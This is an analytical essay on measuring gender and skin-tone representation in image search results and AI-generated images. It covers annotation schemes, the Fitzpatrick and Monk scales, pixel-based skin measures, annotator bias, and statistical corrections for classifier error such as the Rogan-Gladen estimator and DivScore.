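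Gender can also influence judgements about the job, which is why Kay and colleagues chose not to ask annotators which person in a salon was the hairdresser. *Strike a POSE* (2026), an audit of image generators, separates the two judgements. An AI model identifies the profession from visible evidence, with instructions never to infer gender, and the gender label comes from a separate question. The model may still be influenced by gender cues despite the instructions. Auditors could also separate the two questions for human annotators, who could identify the worker from a picture with the faces blurred.

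### Non-binary people

Os Keyes argued in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018) that researchers who build gender recognition software treat gender as one of two values visible in a person's body, an approach that leaves out trans people. Celis and Keswani report that Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested commercial face analysis tools and found that the tools performed poorly for transgender people and couldn't return a non-binary answer. Celis and Keswani accept that their own two categories are too restrictive.

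Human labels have also drawn criticism. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023) argues that annotators can misgender people who had no say in the label, and that those people should be able to state their gender and update it. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) acknowledges that sorting people into "male" and "female", even to study bias, lends legitimacy to the idea that there are only two genders.

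Auditors can't realistically contact everyone in thousands of search results to ask their gender. The objection to labelling perceived gender seems strongest against publishing labels attached to identifiable people, or training software on those labels. An audit that publishes only "11% women" doesn't assign a gender to any particular person, although it still has no category for people who are neither men nor women.

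Researchers disagree about whether to include a non-binary option. Gleason and colleagues include one, worded as a description of appearance. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) describes a scheme with only "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown", on the grounds that non-binary is an identity, which people have to report themselves.

Annotators rarely choose the non-binary option. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, coders chose it in 2% of judgements. The researchers discarded those answers and collected new ones until each face had three "male" or "female" labels, so even a face that a coder had labelled non-binary was classified as male or female. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large image dataset, notes that under 1% of the human gender labels in another dataset, FACET, are non-binary. In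 *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), an AI model labelled 332 of 5,675,715 people non-binary, or about one in 17,000.

These rates don't measure how many non-binary people appear in the pictures, because many non-binary people look like men or women to a stranger, and annotators will label them that way.

Recent work, most of it on image generators and training data, has changed the vocabulary more than the categories. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* offers two options, and *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* defends using two, arguing that pictures rarely contain reliable cues to a non-binary identity. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* adds "ambiguous", and *Strike a POSE* adds "indeterminate". These extra options let annotators avoid guessing about silhouettes, but an unclear picture is not the same as a picture of a non-binary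 person. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports that a sample of images its model labelled as having no recognisable gender showed people in shadow, blurred figures, body parts and infants.

*Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) uses a more promising method to study how pictures portray non-binary and transgender people. It names the identity in the prompt to an image generator, and six annotators then describe what each picture shows, such as whether it contains a person and whether the face is visible, so nobody has to guess an identity. An audit of image search could do the same by searching for "non-binary nurse", but it could not calculate a representation gap because the BLS figures have no non-binary category.

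## Labelling skin tone

Annotators usually agree on gender, and most of their gender labels fall into two categories. Skin tone is continuous, so auditors have to divide it into steps, and the share of people counted as "dark-skinned" depends on where they divide it. Lighting also changes how dark a person looks in a photo, but it rarely changes their apparent gender.

### The Fitzpatrick scale

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick published his scale in 1975 to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, explain that doctors looked at a patient's skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn to judge how easily the skin would burn during light treatment. Type I skin "burns easily, never tans", and type VI skin "never burns, tans profusely". The first version had four types, and Barrett,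 Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, note that Fitzpatrick intended it for white people. Types V and VI came later, to cover people of Asian, Indian and African heritage.

The scale distinguishes more shades of light skin than of dark skin. Schumann and colleagues cite a study in which the standard definitions fitted only 42% of an ethnically diverse group. Two people with visibly different dark skin can both be labelled type VI, so an audit using the scale would not detect that a search engine showed only the lighter of the two.

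A photo also doesn't show whether someone burns or tans. Annotators have to ignore the medical definitions and match the face to a colour, so "type 4" in an audit is a judgement about appearance. Untrained people's judgements roughly match those of dermatologists. On one large set of medical photos, crowd workers came within one type of the dermatologists 71% to 85% of the time. But one type is a wide margin on a six-step scale, especially if the auditor reduces the six types to two.

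### The Monk scale

Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies skin tone and inequality, designed a scale of ten colour swatches, from light to dark, that Google released in 2022. The scale is not based on how easily skin burns. Schumann and colleagues, including Monk, report that he chose the tones to capture the diversity of skin colour across the Americas.

Ten steps are a compromise, since annotators struggle to tell apart the 36 shades on an older chart by Felix von Luschan. Even ten may be too many for one person to label reliably. Lu (2025) built *TrueSkin*, a dataset for testing skin tone recognition, and kept an image only if at least four of six annotators gave it the same label. With the Monk and von Luschan scales, fewer than 30% of images passed, so Lu switched to six steps based on appearance alone.

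In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) gave annotators more help, with a ten-page protocol that told them to ignore race and lighting and showed them reference photos of each Monk tone in different light. The annotators still chose exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but they came within one step of each other 88% of the time.

The choice between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales may matter less than the debate about them suggests. Barrett and colleagues asked 165 people to mark skin tones on a continuous slider, shown above either the six Fitzpatrick colours or the ten Monk colours. The ratings on the two versions matched closely, and neither scale produced significantly better agreement. But the slider let people answer between two colours, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they must pick a single colour.

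Both scales also measure skin colour only from light to dark. Gleason and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out hue, such as how red or yellow the skin is. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) reports that critics have found the scales' colours inconsistent, especially in print.

### Measuring skin tone from pixels

Software can avoid disagreements between annotators by calculating skin tone from the colours in the photo. The most common measure, the individual typology angle (ITA), uses two numbers from the standard CIELAB colour system. L\* measures lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b\* is higher for yellower colours and lower for bluer ones.

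$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

The last term converts the result to degrees. A larger angle means lighter skin, and researchers usually divide the angles into six categories from very light to dark.

The trouble is that L\* and b\* describe the colour in the photo, which depends on the light as well as the skin. Suppose a well-exposed photo of a face gives L\* = 65 and b\* = 18, and the photographer takes two more pictures with twice and half as much light. If the camera does no other processing, the numbers change like this:

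| Exposure | L\* | b\* | ITA | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the light | 86 | 22.7 | 58° | Very light |
| Normal | 65 | 18 | 40° | Intermediate |
| Half the light | 48 | 14.3 | −7° | Brown |

By the cut-offs that dermatologists commonly use, the same person can be classed as "very light" in one photo and "brown" in another. Coloured light also causes errors. Warm indoor light raises b\*, which makes pale skin measure darker and dark skin measure lighter if lightness stays the same.

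Researchers can try to remove the effect of lighting first. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, measured 3,200 AI-generated portraits this way, and the same method would work on search results:

1. Even out the contrast in the lightness of the image, then average the result with the original so that the correction isn't too strong.
2. Estimate the colour of the light from the brightest pixels in the background and correct for it. Ordinary colour correction assumes that the average colour of a picture is grey, which would drain the colour from a face that fills the frame.
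3. Locate the face and keep only skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips.
4. Sort the skin pixels into four groups by colour, average the largest groups, and match the result to the nearest colour on the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales.

Makeup remains a problem. Many of the women in Balestri's portraits wore blush, which made their skin measure darker. In an audit, makeup alone could create a measured difference in skin tone between men and women.

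Simpler pixel methods do badly on ordinary photos. Schumann and colleagues matched the average skin colour to the nearest Monk tone, but the software that located the skin included parts of the background and missed parts of the face, particularly on dark skin. The matches were still inaccurate when the researchers drew a box around bare skin by hand. Matias and colleagues note that a person with the darkest Monk tone can look like tone 3 in strong light. A pixel-based tool in their comparison chose the right Monk tone for 12% of faces and came within one step for 28%, while random guessing would give 10% and 28%. In Lu's test, ITA gave the right category for 25% of images, while always answering "dark", the most common label, would have been right for 23%.

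Lighting probably differs between jobs, for instance between surgeons under theatre lamps and miners underground, so an audit based on pixels could record a difference in lighting as a difference in the skin tone of the people shown. These errors would partly cancel out over thousands of images if lighting varied at random.

### From six types to two

Celis and Keswani asked three annotators to place the main person in each of their 2019 Google images on the Fitzpatrick scale. Only about 40% of all images got a majority label:

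| Type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all images | 15% | 14% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 40% |

Celis and Keswani then merged types 1 to 3 into "fair" and types 4 to 6 into "dark". This raised the share of images with a label to 62% (52% fair and 10% dark). The added images are those where no two annotators chose the same type but at least two chose types in the same group, such as a face labelled 1, 2 and 3. Most of these disagreements were probably between neighbouring types, as in the tests by Matias and colleagues.

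Auditors can keep more detail by using the median, or middle answer, as Schumann and colleagues did. If all three annotators choose a type, the median is on the dark side exactly when at least two of their answers are, so it produces the same fair and dark labels as merging. It also places each of these images on the full scale, so later researchers can divide the scale at a different point.

Like the 26% for women, the 10% for dark-skinned people is a share of all images. As a share of the images with a skin tone label, it is:

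$$\frac{10}{52 + 10} = 0.16$$

Celis and Keswani themselves report an average of 16% for the top 50 results per job. The share is about the same among images where the annotators agreed on a type, at 6 out of 40, or 15%. So discarding the images on which they disagreed wouldn't have changed the balance of fair and dark skin much.

### Moving the cut

The line between types 3 and 4 divides the scale neatly in half, but nothing about skin makes it the right place. The share of dark-skinned people changes a lot if the line moves. These figures use only images with a majority type, because the shares after merging depend on individual answers:

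| Types counted as dark | Share of all images | Share of images with a majority type |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 25% | 63% |
| 3 to 6 | 11% | 28% |
| 4 to 6 (the line used) | 6% | 15% |
| 5 and 6 | 4% | 10% |
| 6 only | 2% | 5% |

Every row uses the same search results, but moving the line one type toward the light end nearly doubles the share, and moving it one type toward the dark end cuts the share by a third.

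Celis and Keswani's line between fair and dark skin also falls where annotators have the most difficulty, between types 3 and 4. In *Fairness is in the details* (2025), a study of how to audit collections of face images, three non-experts could hardly tell these two types apart, and the researchers merged them. Under Celis and Keswani's line, a face labelled 3, 3 and 4 counts as fair, but it counts as dark if one annotator changes a 3 to a 4.

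No cutoff between light and dark skin separates people by race. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) measured skin lightness in photos of 258 sports players. It ranged from about 21 to 70 for players classified as Black and from about 42 to 77 for the others. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) also notes that race and skin tone don't correspond one to one.

### Skin tone and gender together

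Of Celis and Keswani's images, 57% have both a gender label and a fair or dark label. The four combinations are easy to misread, because the paper introduces them with the words "amongst these", as if they were shares of the 57%. But they add up to 57, so they must be shares of all images. The second column below converts them:

| | Share of all images | Share of images with both labels |
|---|---|---|
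| Fair-skinned men | 27% | 47% |
| Fair-skinned women | 21% | 37% |
| Dark-skinned men | 6% | 11% |
| Dark-skinned women | 3% | 5% |

The introduction to the same paper gives 7% for dark-skinned men, which is probably a rounding difference.

Women make up 44% of the fair-skinned people (21 out of 48) but only about a third of the dark-skinned people (3 out of 9). The second figure is uncertain because of rounding, but it is at most 39%. An audit that measured gender and skin tone separately would show too few women and few dark-skinned people, but would miss that dark-skinned women are scarcer than you would expect from those two results.

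Celis and Keswani also looked for images of dark-skinned women in jobs where most workers are men, and of dark-skinned men in jobs where most workers are women. For 35 of the 96 jobs, the top 100 results contained no such images.

Dark-skinned women made up 5% of the labelled images in the top 50 results on average. At that rate, a job with 57 fully labelled images would have about three images of dark-skinned women, and chance alone would leave only about five of the 96 jobs with none. The actual number is much higher, partly because some searches show few people at all and partly because these images must be concentrated in certain jobs. The count also includes only images with both gender and skin tone labels, so a job counted as having none may have had a dark-skinned woman in a picture that annotators couldn't agree on.

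### Skin tone in everyday searches

Gleason and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on skin tone in ordinary search results, because they studied what real users look for.

The researchers recruited US residents through the survey company YouGov, and 926 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches between August and December 2020. They started with 54,070 different image searches and removed those where fewer than a quarter of the results showed people. Then they removed searches for particular people, such as celebrities, and searches that returned sexual images, and removed others that didn't fit by hand. This left 1,481 open-ended searches for people, such as "tuxedo", "covid patients" and "stretching". With a labelling budget of $4,500, they sampled 220 of these from the 15 most common categories.

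The top 15 results from both Google and Bing were collected for each search in August 2022, from Boston and without a user profile. At least two Mechanical Turk workers placed each visible face on the Monk Skin Tone scale.

Most images showed people with light skin. Tones 1 to 3 made up 63% to 69% of Google's images and 67% to 72% of Bing's, and the most common tone on both search engines was 2 out of 10. The average tone was 3.19 on Google and 2.99 on Bing, a small but statistically significant difference. The average in all 15 categories was lighter than 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, and Gleason and colleagues couldn't distinguish the categories from one another by skin tone. People with the two lightest tones were also significantly more likely to look feminine.

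These figures describe what people see when they don't mention race or gender, because Gleason and colleagues excluded 306 searches that did, such as those containing "Black" or "women". Black participants used the word "Black" in roughly 10% of their searches for people, compared with about 1% for other participants, so some Black users apparently have to specify their race to see people who look like them.

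The skin tone labels are much less certain than the gender labels, with a kappa of only 0.44 to 0.52 even with partial credit for near misses. The quality check was also lenient, accepting any answer within three steps of the researchers' answer. Someone who labelled every face 2 would have passed whenever the researchers chose 5 or lighter.

A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean careless labelling, however. Kappa of this kind is roughly the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between faces:

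$$\kappa \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{faces}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{faces}} + \sigma^2_{\text{errors}}}$$

Suppose annotators' errors have a variance of 1, so they are typically off by about one step. If the faces are spread evenly over all ten Monk tones, their variance is 8.25 and kappa is 0.89. If they are spread evenly over the four lightest tones, their variance is 1.25 and kappa is 0.56. Kappa is therefore lower for search results that show mostly light-skinned people, even when the annotators are equally accurate. This probably explains much of the contrast with Matias and colleagues, who chose 100 people from each of the ten tones and report 0.94 on a similar measure. Their annotators also had better instructions and could look at several photos of the same person.

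### Who does the labelling

Gleason and colleagues asked their 683 workers to report their own skin tone on the Monk scale. Workers with darker skin gave darker labels, with a correlation of 0.21, so a worker's own tone accounts for only about 4% of the variation in labels. But most workers were light-skinned, so their small individual tendencies to give lighter labels added up.

To test how much annotators' own skin tones affected the labels, Gleason and colleagues reweighted the labels as if the annotators had been spread evenly over tones 1 to 9 (nobody reported 10). The average rose from 3.19 to 3.55 on Google and from 2.99 to 3.41 on Bing. The people in the images still looked mostly light-skinned, but the reweighting moved the averages by about 0.4 steps, twice the original difference between the two search engines. Comparing audits that used different annotators is therefore risky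 when the gap is that small.

The correlation may come from how workers use the swatches rather than from a tendency to see others as closer to their own colour. The workers rated themselves and the photos on the same swatches, so someone who tends to pick darker swatches would rate both darker. Having someone else rate a photo of each worker would help tell the two explanations apart.

Barrett and colleagues looked for the same effect and found only a weak trend that wasn't statistically significant. This doesn't contradict Gleason and colleagues. The strongest version of the trend corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32, which is larger than 0.21, but Barrett and colleagues had 165 annotators, 78% of them white and few with dark skin. An experiment of that size can easily miss a real effect.

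Other features of the task did matter in Barrett and colleagues' experiment. Annotators agreed more about portraits than about close-ups of skin without a face. A face gives more information about the lighting, but it also suggests the person's race, and annotators may have used that to decide how dark the skin was, much as a job title can influence a gender label. Annotators also gave narrower ranges, a sign of greater confidence, when the scale ran from dark to light instead of light to dark. Few audits would let a reader check for such effects. Of 50 computer vision papers that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, only nine described the labelling process, analysed uncertainty and reported the resulting distribution of skin tones. Celis and Keswani's was one of the nine.

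Schumann and colleagues tested whether annotators from different countries see skin tone differently. They first asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to label 18 people, once in a good photo and once in a poorly lit one. For one person whom Monk had placed at tone 6, the photographers in India mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and those in the United States 5 to 7. But only three of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant, and about two would be expected by chance.

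The second test is stronger. Trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines labelled 1,515 photos of 19 people, with five annotators per country for each photo. Annotators within a country agreed closely, and labels differed significantly between countries. The differences were modest but persisted in a set of 86,809 faces from ordinary web photos. The median label across all five countries was within one step of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people, and poor lighting made little difference.

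Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators for difficult images, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. This makes sense for a dataset used around the world, but an audit of what Americans see needs annotators who resemble American searchers. Gleason and colleagues' even spread of skin tones doesn't resemble the US population either, though it is useful as a check.

Annotators' professions can also affect how they judge skin tone. In a pilot study, Schumann and colleagues found that some dermatologists tried to judge the skin under a person's clothes because sunlight had not affected it. Photographers judged the visible skin and allowed for the lighting, which is closer to what a viewer does and better suited to an audit.

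### People against AI models

Auditors can now ask multimodal AI models, which accept images and text, to label skin tone. Lu tested five open models on 7,299 images, about three quarters of them AI-generated, and asked each model for a one-word description of the person's skin. The models matched the human label 40% to 49% of the time. They tended to give medium tones lighter labels than people did, and they often labelled brown skin as dark.

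The human annotators did better, but the comparison overstates their advantage because their own answers decided the labels. Lu kept an image only if at least four of the six annotators agreed, so the annotators were almost certain to score well, matching the final label for at least 67% of the images on average. The test also left out images that people found ambiguous, which further inflates the human advantage.

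The method also put the models at a disadvantage. Lu translated their one-word answers into six categories, so that "Caucasian" became "light" and "Black" became "dark". A model that described a tanned white person as "Caucasian" was therefore marked wrong, even though the word describes race rather than skin tone. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well be more accurate. For an audit, the direction of the errors matters more than the overall accuracy. A model that labels medium tones as light would make search results look less diverse than they do to people, and labelling more images wouldn't fix this.

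Training a model specifically for skin tone works better. Matias and colleagues trained one on their own labelled photos. For people who were not in the training photos, its prediction was within one Monk step of the label 87% of the time, about as often as human annotators were within one step of each other. It did much better with the whole photo than with a cut-out of the skin, presumably because the rest of the photo gives clues about the lighting. On FACET, a separate collection of everyday photos with its own human labels, its predictions were within one step 70% of the time.

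## Classifiers, labelling errors and estimates from few labels

Lam and colleagues analysed over 10,000 images for their US results and collected another 30,236 to compare 18 countries. Collecting three human labels for every face would have been slow, so they trained a classifier, software that assigns each picture to a category. Classifiers mislabel some faces, and these mistakes bias the estimated share of women in a predictable direction, even over a large number of images. An auditor who knows how often the classifier is wrong can therefore partly correct the estimate.

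### How errors change a share

Let *p* be the true share of women among the people pictured, meaning the share that careful human labellers would find. Suppose the classifier labels a fraction *a* of the women as women, and wrongly labels a fraction *b* of the men as women. The measured share *q* is then:

$$q = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

A classifier that correctly labels 90% of women and 90% of men would report 26% women on a page with 20 women and 80 men, because it would label 18 of the women and 8 of the men as women. On a page with 80 women and 20 men, it would report 74%. The errors move the estimates for unbalanced pages towards 50% because more people from the larger group are mislabelled. They also shrink the measured difference between pages, in this case from 60 percentage points to 48.

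Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction:

$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

Subtracting *b* removes the share of women that the classifier would report on a page showing only men. Dividing by *a* − *b* then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people who have a disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails when *a* equals *b*. The classifier is then equally likely to label men and women as women, so its labels contain no information about the true share of women.

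### How Pew built and tested its classifier

Lam and colleagues used transfer learning, which means adapting a neural network already trained for another task. They started with VGG16, a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in 1.2 million photos, and added new layers to sort faces into male and female. They first trained only the new layers, so that the early, random adjustments wouldn't damage what the network had already learned, then also retrained the top four layers of the original network. Separate software found and cropped each face, so the classifier could make little use of the setting.

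The training data consisted of 14,351 male and 12,630 female faces from seven sources. The team wanted a racially varied set because earlier research had found that commercial tools were less accurate for some racial groups. The sources included Brazilian politicians, Black and Asian celebrities, and the results of searches such as "French man" for the 100 most populous countries. The country searches supplied just over half of the faces.

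The classifier was 95% accurate on 6,604 faces that the team had kept out of training, but only 88% accurate on faces from the actual job searches. For the second test, three online workers labelled each face in a random sample of 996, and the team compared the classifier with the 924 faces on which all three agreed. Accuracy probably dropped because the team had removed blurry, small and obscured faces from the training data. Job searches return plenty of these, and they made up many of the classifier's mistakes. Accuracy on the whole set is probably below 88%, because the test left out the 72 faces without a unanimous label, and faces that confuse people are presumably hard for software too.

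Accuracy alone isn't enough for the correction, which needs separate rates for women and men. Lam and colleagues don't state them directly, but they do report that precision for men was 0.93 (93% of the faces labelled male were men) and recall was 0.90 (the classifier labelled 90% of the men male). If *M* is the share of men in the sample, the two kinds of mistake must add up to the 12% of faces that the classifier got wrong:

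$$0.10M + 0.90M \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} = 0.12$$

The first term is men labelled as women and the second is women labelled as men. Solving gives *M* ≈ 0.715, so the 924 faces break down roughly as follows:

| | Labelled male | Labelled female | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 661 men | 595 | 66 | 90% |
| 263 women | 45 | 218 | 83% |

So *a* is about 0.83 and *b* about 0.10. Because the published figures are rounded, *a* could be from 0.79 to 0.86. Lam and colleagues say the model performs slightly worse for female faces, but it mislabelled women nearly twice as often as men.

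### What the errors do to Pew's findings

With these rates, the formula becomes *q* = 0.10 + 0.73*p*. A page showing only men would be measured as 10% women, and a page showing only women as 83%. A page where 95% of the people are women would be measured as 79%.

That last figure matters because Lam and colleagues call a job predominantly male or female if at least 80% of its workers are of one gender. By this rule, one gender dominated 38% of the 105 jobs in the BLS data but only 21% of the image searches. They concluded that image results show more gender diversity than really exists. But because of the classifier's errors, a page must be about 96% women before the classifier labels 80% of the people on it as women, so it would miss nearly every search dominated by women.

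Lam and colleagues published the shares for all 105 jobs, so anyone can redo the count. A page with exactly 20% women should read as 24.6%, and one with exactly 80% as 68.4%. Moving the two cut-offs to these values gives the last row:

| | Mostly men | Mostly women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce (BLS) | 21 jobs | 19 jobs | 40 (38%) |
| Images, as measured | 19 jobs | 3 jobs | 22 (21%) |
| Images, after correction | 30 jobs | 11 jobs | 41 (39%) |

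After the correction, the extra diversity disappears and the totals for the images and the workforce match almost exactly, but the searches have more male-dominated jobs and fewer female-dominated ones than the workforce does. Even if the classifier had been right about 95% of both men and women, as the first test suggested, the corrected total would be 31 jobs (30%), which would close about half of the gap.

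Errors are probably only part of the explanation, since customers and patients in the photos also make results look more mixed. The corrected count is somewhat too high, because each job has only around 100 faces and the correction magnifies chance variation, which pushes some jobs over the threshold.

The correction also affects how Pew's results compare with those of Kay and colleagues, who used human labels and found some evidence of stereotype exaggeration. Pew's results seem to show the opposite, but the two studies may not conflict, because classifier errors shift the estimates for every extreme page towards the middle and so hide exaggeration.

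Pew's examples of jobs where images show too many women are weaker than they look. This table compares the measured shares with what the classifier would report for a page that matched the workforce exactly:

| Job | Women in the workforce | Expected from a matching page | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 2% | 12% | 9% |
| Machinist | 5% | 14% | 11% |
| Truck driver | 6% | 15% | 15% |
| Mechanic | 2% | 12% | 24% |
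| Aircraft pilot | 6% | 15% | 27% |

Labelling errors alone could produce the results for the first three jobs. They could produce the results for mechanics and pilots only if the classifier mislabelled more than a fifth of the men in those searches. Correcting for errors widens the largest shortfall, which is for bill collectors. Women are 71% of bill collectors but 20% of the people in the images before the correction and 13% after it.

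Correcting for the classifier's errors hardly changes the overall average. The two kinds of error cancel out on a page with 37% women, and Pew's overall figure was close to that, at 40%, so the corrected figure is 41%. Women are then about five points below their share of the workforce instead of six, and underrepresented in 58% of jobs instead of 57%. But by my count of the published table, women switch between being overrepresented and underrepresented in about 20 of the 105 jobs. They go from overrepresented to underrepresented among building inspectors and chefs, for instance, and in the other direction among receptionists and veterinarians.

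### Why the correction is only a rough guide

The correction assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same in every search, but the results for "chief executive" suggest that they aren't. The classifier measured 10.2% women, which the correction reduces to 0.3%. Yet human labellers found 11% women in the results for "CEO" in 2013, and Keswani and Celis (2021), in *Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples*, cite about 11 women among the top 100 results in 2019. If the true share in 2018 was also about 11%, average error rates would have produced a reading of 18%. The classifier probably made very few mistakes on executives, who tend to appear in sharp, well-lit portraits.

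If the classifier did better than average on executives, it must have done worse on other jobs, probably those where people wear helmets or look down at their work. The correction is therefore too strong for some jobs and too weak for others. The overall figure of 41% is fairly reliable because the correction uses error rates averaged across all jobs, but the corrected shares for single jobs are rough.

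The correction can also produce impossible values. The measured share of women among plumbers is 9.1%, below the 10% that the formula gives for a page with no women, so the corrected share is slightly negative. The usual solution is to report zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when applying the same correction to an AI model's judgements of scientific reviews. The measured shares for models (87.5% women) and dietitians (84.6%) are also impossible under the formula, which allows at most 83%. Such results may come from chance or from error rates that don't fit the job.

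The corrected share is also less certain than the measured one, because dividing by 0.73 makes chance variation 1.37 times as large and the error rates are estimated from a sample. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval performs poorly, and several alternatives treat the error rates as known. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* accounts for uncertainty in both the data and the error rates by redrawing them at random 10,000 times and recording how much the result varies. Pew's overall figure is uncertain by about three points in either direction.

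The formula also leaves out people whom the software never detects. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, tested Google's commercial image recognition tool on pictures of and by members of the US Congress. In official portraits, the tool recognised 85.8% of the men and 75.5% of the women. In photos that the politicians had posted on Twitter, it recognised 45.3% of the men whom human labellers saw and only 25.8% of the women. If a page of such photos showed equal numbers of men and women, the people recognised would be 36% women, even if the tool never confused the two:

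$$\frac{25.8}{25.8 + 45.3} = 0.36$$

Google has since removed gender labels from the tool, and Lam and colleagues used different software to find faces. They cite an accuracy of 99.4% for it, but that figure comes from a test of identifying whether two photos show the same person, which doesn't measure how many faces the software misses. An auditor can check for missed people by having annotators count the men and women in a sample of whole images instead of labelling only the faces the software found.

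### High accuracy on the wrong pictures

Celis and Keswani tested a publicly available, pre-trained gender classifier on celebrity photos and on Google image results for occupations. It was wrong on 5% of the celebrity photos but about 30% of the occupation results, so an auditor who had tested it only on celebrities would have underestimated its error rate on search results.

They also tried to balance the results with this classifier by picking equal numbers of images labelled male and female for each job. On average, only 36% of the chosen images were anti-stereotypical, instead of 50%. The formula helps explain this. Suppose 20 of 100 available pictures show women and the classifier is wrong 30% of the time for both genders. It labels 14 of the 20 women correctly but also labels 24 of the 80 men as women, so most of the pictures it labels female show men.

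The following table gives the measured share of women for three levels of accuracy. The last column uses the 96.4% agreement between a multimodal model and a human rater that a 2025 study reports (more on this below), and the last two columns assume equal error rates for men and women:

| True share of women | Pew's classifier (83% and 90% right) | 70% right | 96.4% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 31% | 5% |
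| 10% | 17% | 34% | 13% |
| 40% | 39% | 46% | 41% |
| 80% | 68% | 62% | 78% |
| 95% | 79% | 68% | 92% |

Even the best of the three gives an estimate more than double the true share of women when that share is 2%. Estimating small shares requires very accurate labels, which is a particular problem for male-dominated trades.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested the correction for classifier error rates on AI-generated faces. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two image generators, and compared the resulting share of women with a classifier's estimate. The estimate from a classifier with about 97% accuracy was off by 4.98% of the true value, or about three percentage points if the true share were 60%. Correcting for the error rates reduced the error to 0.62%. Some earlier studies had reported improvements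 in image generators of 2.35% or less, which is smaller than the uncorrected error.

The correction worked even when Teo and colleagues took one classifier's error rates from a separate collection of celebrity portraits. This is good evidence that error rates carry over between sets of similar pictures, in this case clear faces. It isn't evidence that they carry over from portraits to image search results for occupations, where Celis and Keswani's classifier did much worse.

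### DivScore: estimating a share without labelling each picture

Keswani and Celis proposed a method that skips labelling each picture. DivScore, as they call it, compares a collection of images with a small set of labelled examples and estimates the balance of two groups from how similar the pictures are. It works like this for gender:

1. Choose a control set, for example 25 pictures of women and 25 of men, with known labels.
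2. Turn every picture into a list of numbers using a network trained to recognise objects. Keswani and Celis used VGG16, the network that Pew adapted, but without retraining it.
3. Calculate how similar the collection is, on average, to the women in the control set, and do the same for the men. The similarity of two pictures depends on the angle between their lists of numbers.
4. Calculate two baselines within the control set. One is the average similarity between pictures of different genders, and the other is the average similarity between pictures of the same gender.
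5. Put each result from step 3 on a scale where the different-gender baseline is 0 and the same-gender baseline is 1, and subtract the men's score from the women's.

Suppose the collection's average similarity is 0.55 to the women and 0.45 to the men. The different-gender baseline is 0.4 and the same-gender baseline is 0.6. The scores are:

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.4}{0.6 - 0.4} = 0.75 \qquad \frac{0.45 - 0.4}{0.6 - 0.4} = 0.25$$

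If 75% of the pictures show women and 25% show men, the difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The difference would be 1 if all the pictures showed women, −1 if they all showed men, and 0 if they were evenly split.

Suppose a fraction *p* of the pictures in a collection show women. Those pictures should have an average similarity of 0.6 to the women in the control set, and the pictures of men an average of 0.4. The collection's average is therefore 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), and rescaling it gives *p*. The method doesn't need a correct label for any single picture, as long as the averages are right.

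Keswani and Celis prove that the estimate is close to the truth with a probability of about 90%. The error shrinks as the control set grows and as the gap between the two baselines widens. The size of the collection matters little, because the control set only has to grow with the logarithm of that size. In practice the guarantee is too weak to use. In their gender test it allowed an error of up to 5 on a scale from −1 to 1. The errors they observed were at most 0.5, but even that is 25 percentage points in the share of women. The guaranteed error falls with the square root of the size of the control set, so reducing it from 5 to 0.1 would take about 125,000 labelled pictures instead of 50.

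### Where DivScore works and where it could fail

Keswani and Celis tested the method on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from six countries, already labelled by gender and skin type. They drew control sets of 50 from 200 of the portraits and used the rest to build collections of 500 that ranged from 0% to 100% women. They repeated this 100 times with new control sets. The gender estimates were close to the true values throughout.

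For skin tone, the estimates were right on average but varied a lot from one control set to another, so an auditor with a single control set could be far off. They varied more than the gender estimates because the gap between the same-group and different-group baselines was only 0.08 for skin tone, compared with about 0.35 for gender. The skin tone gap was small because a network trained on objects barely distinguishes light-skinned from dark-skinned people.

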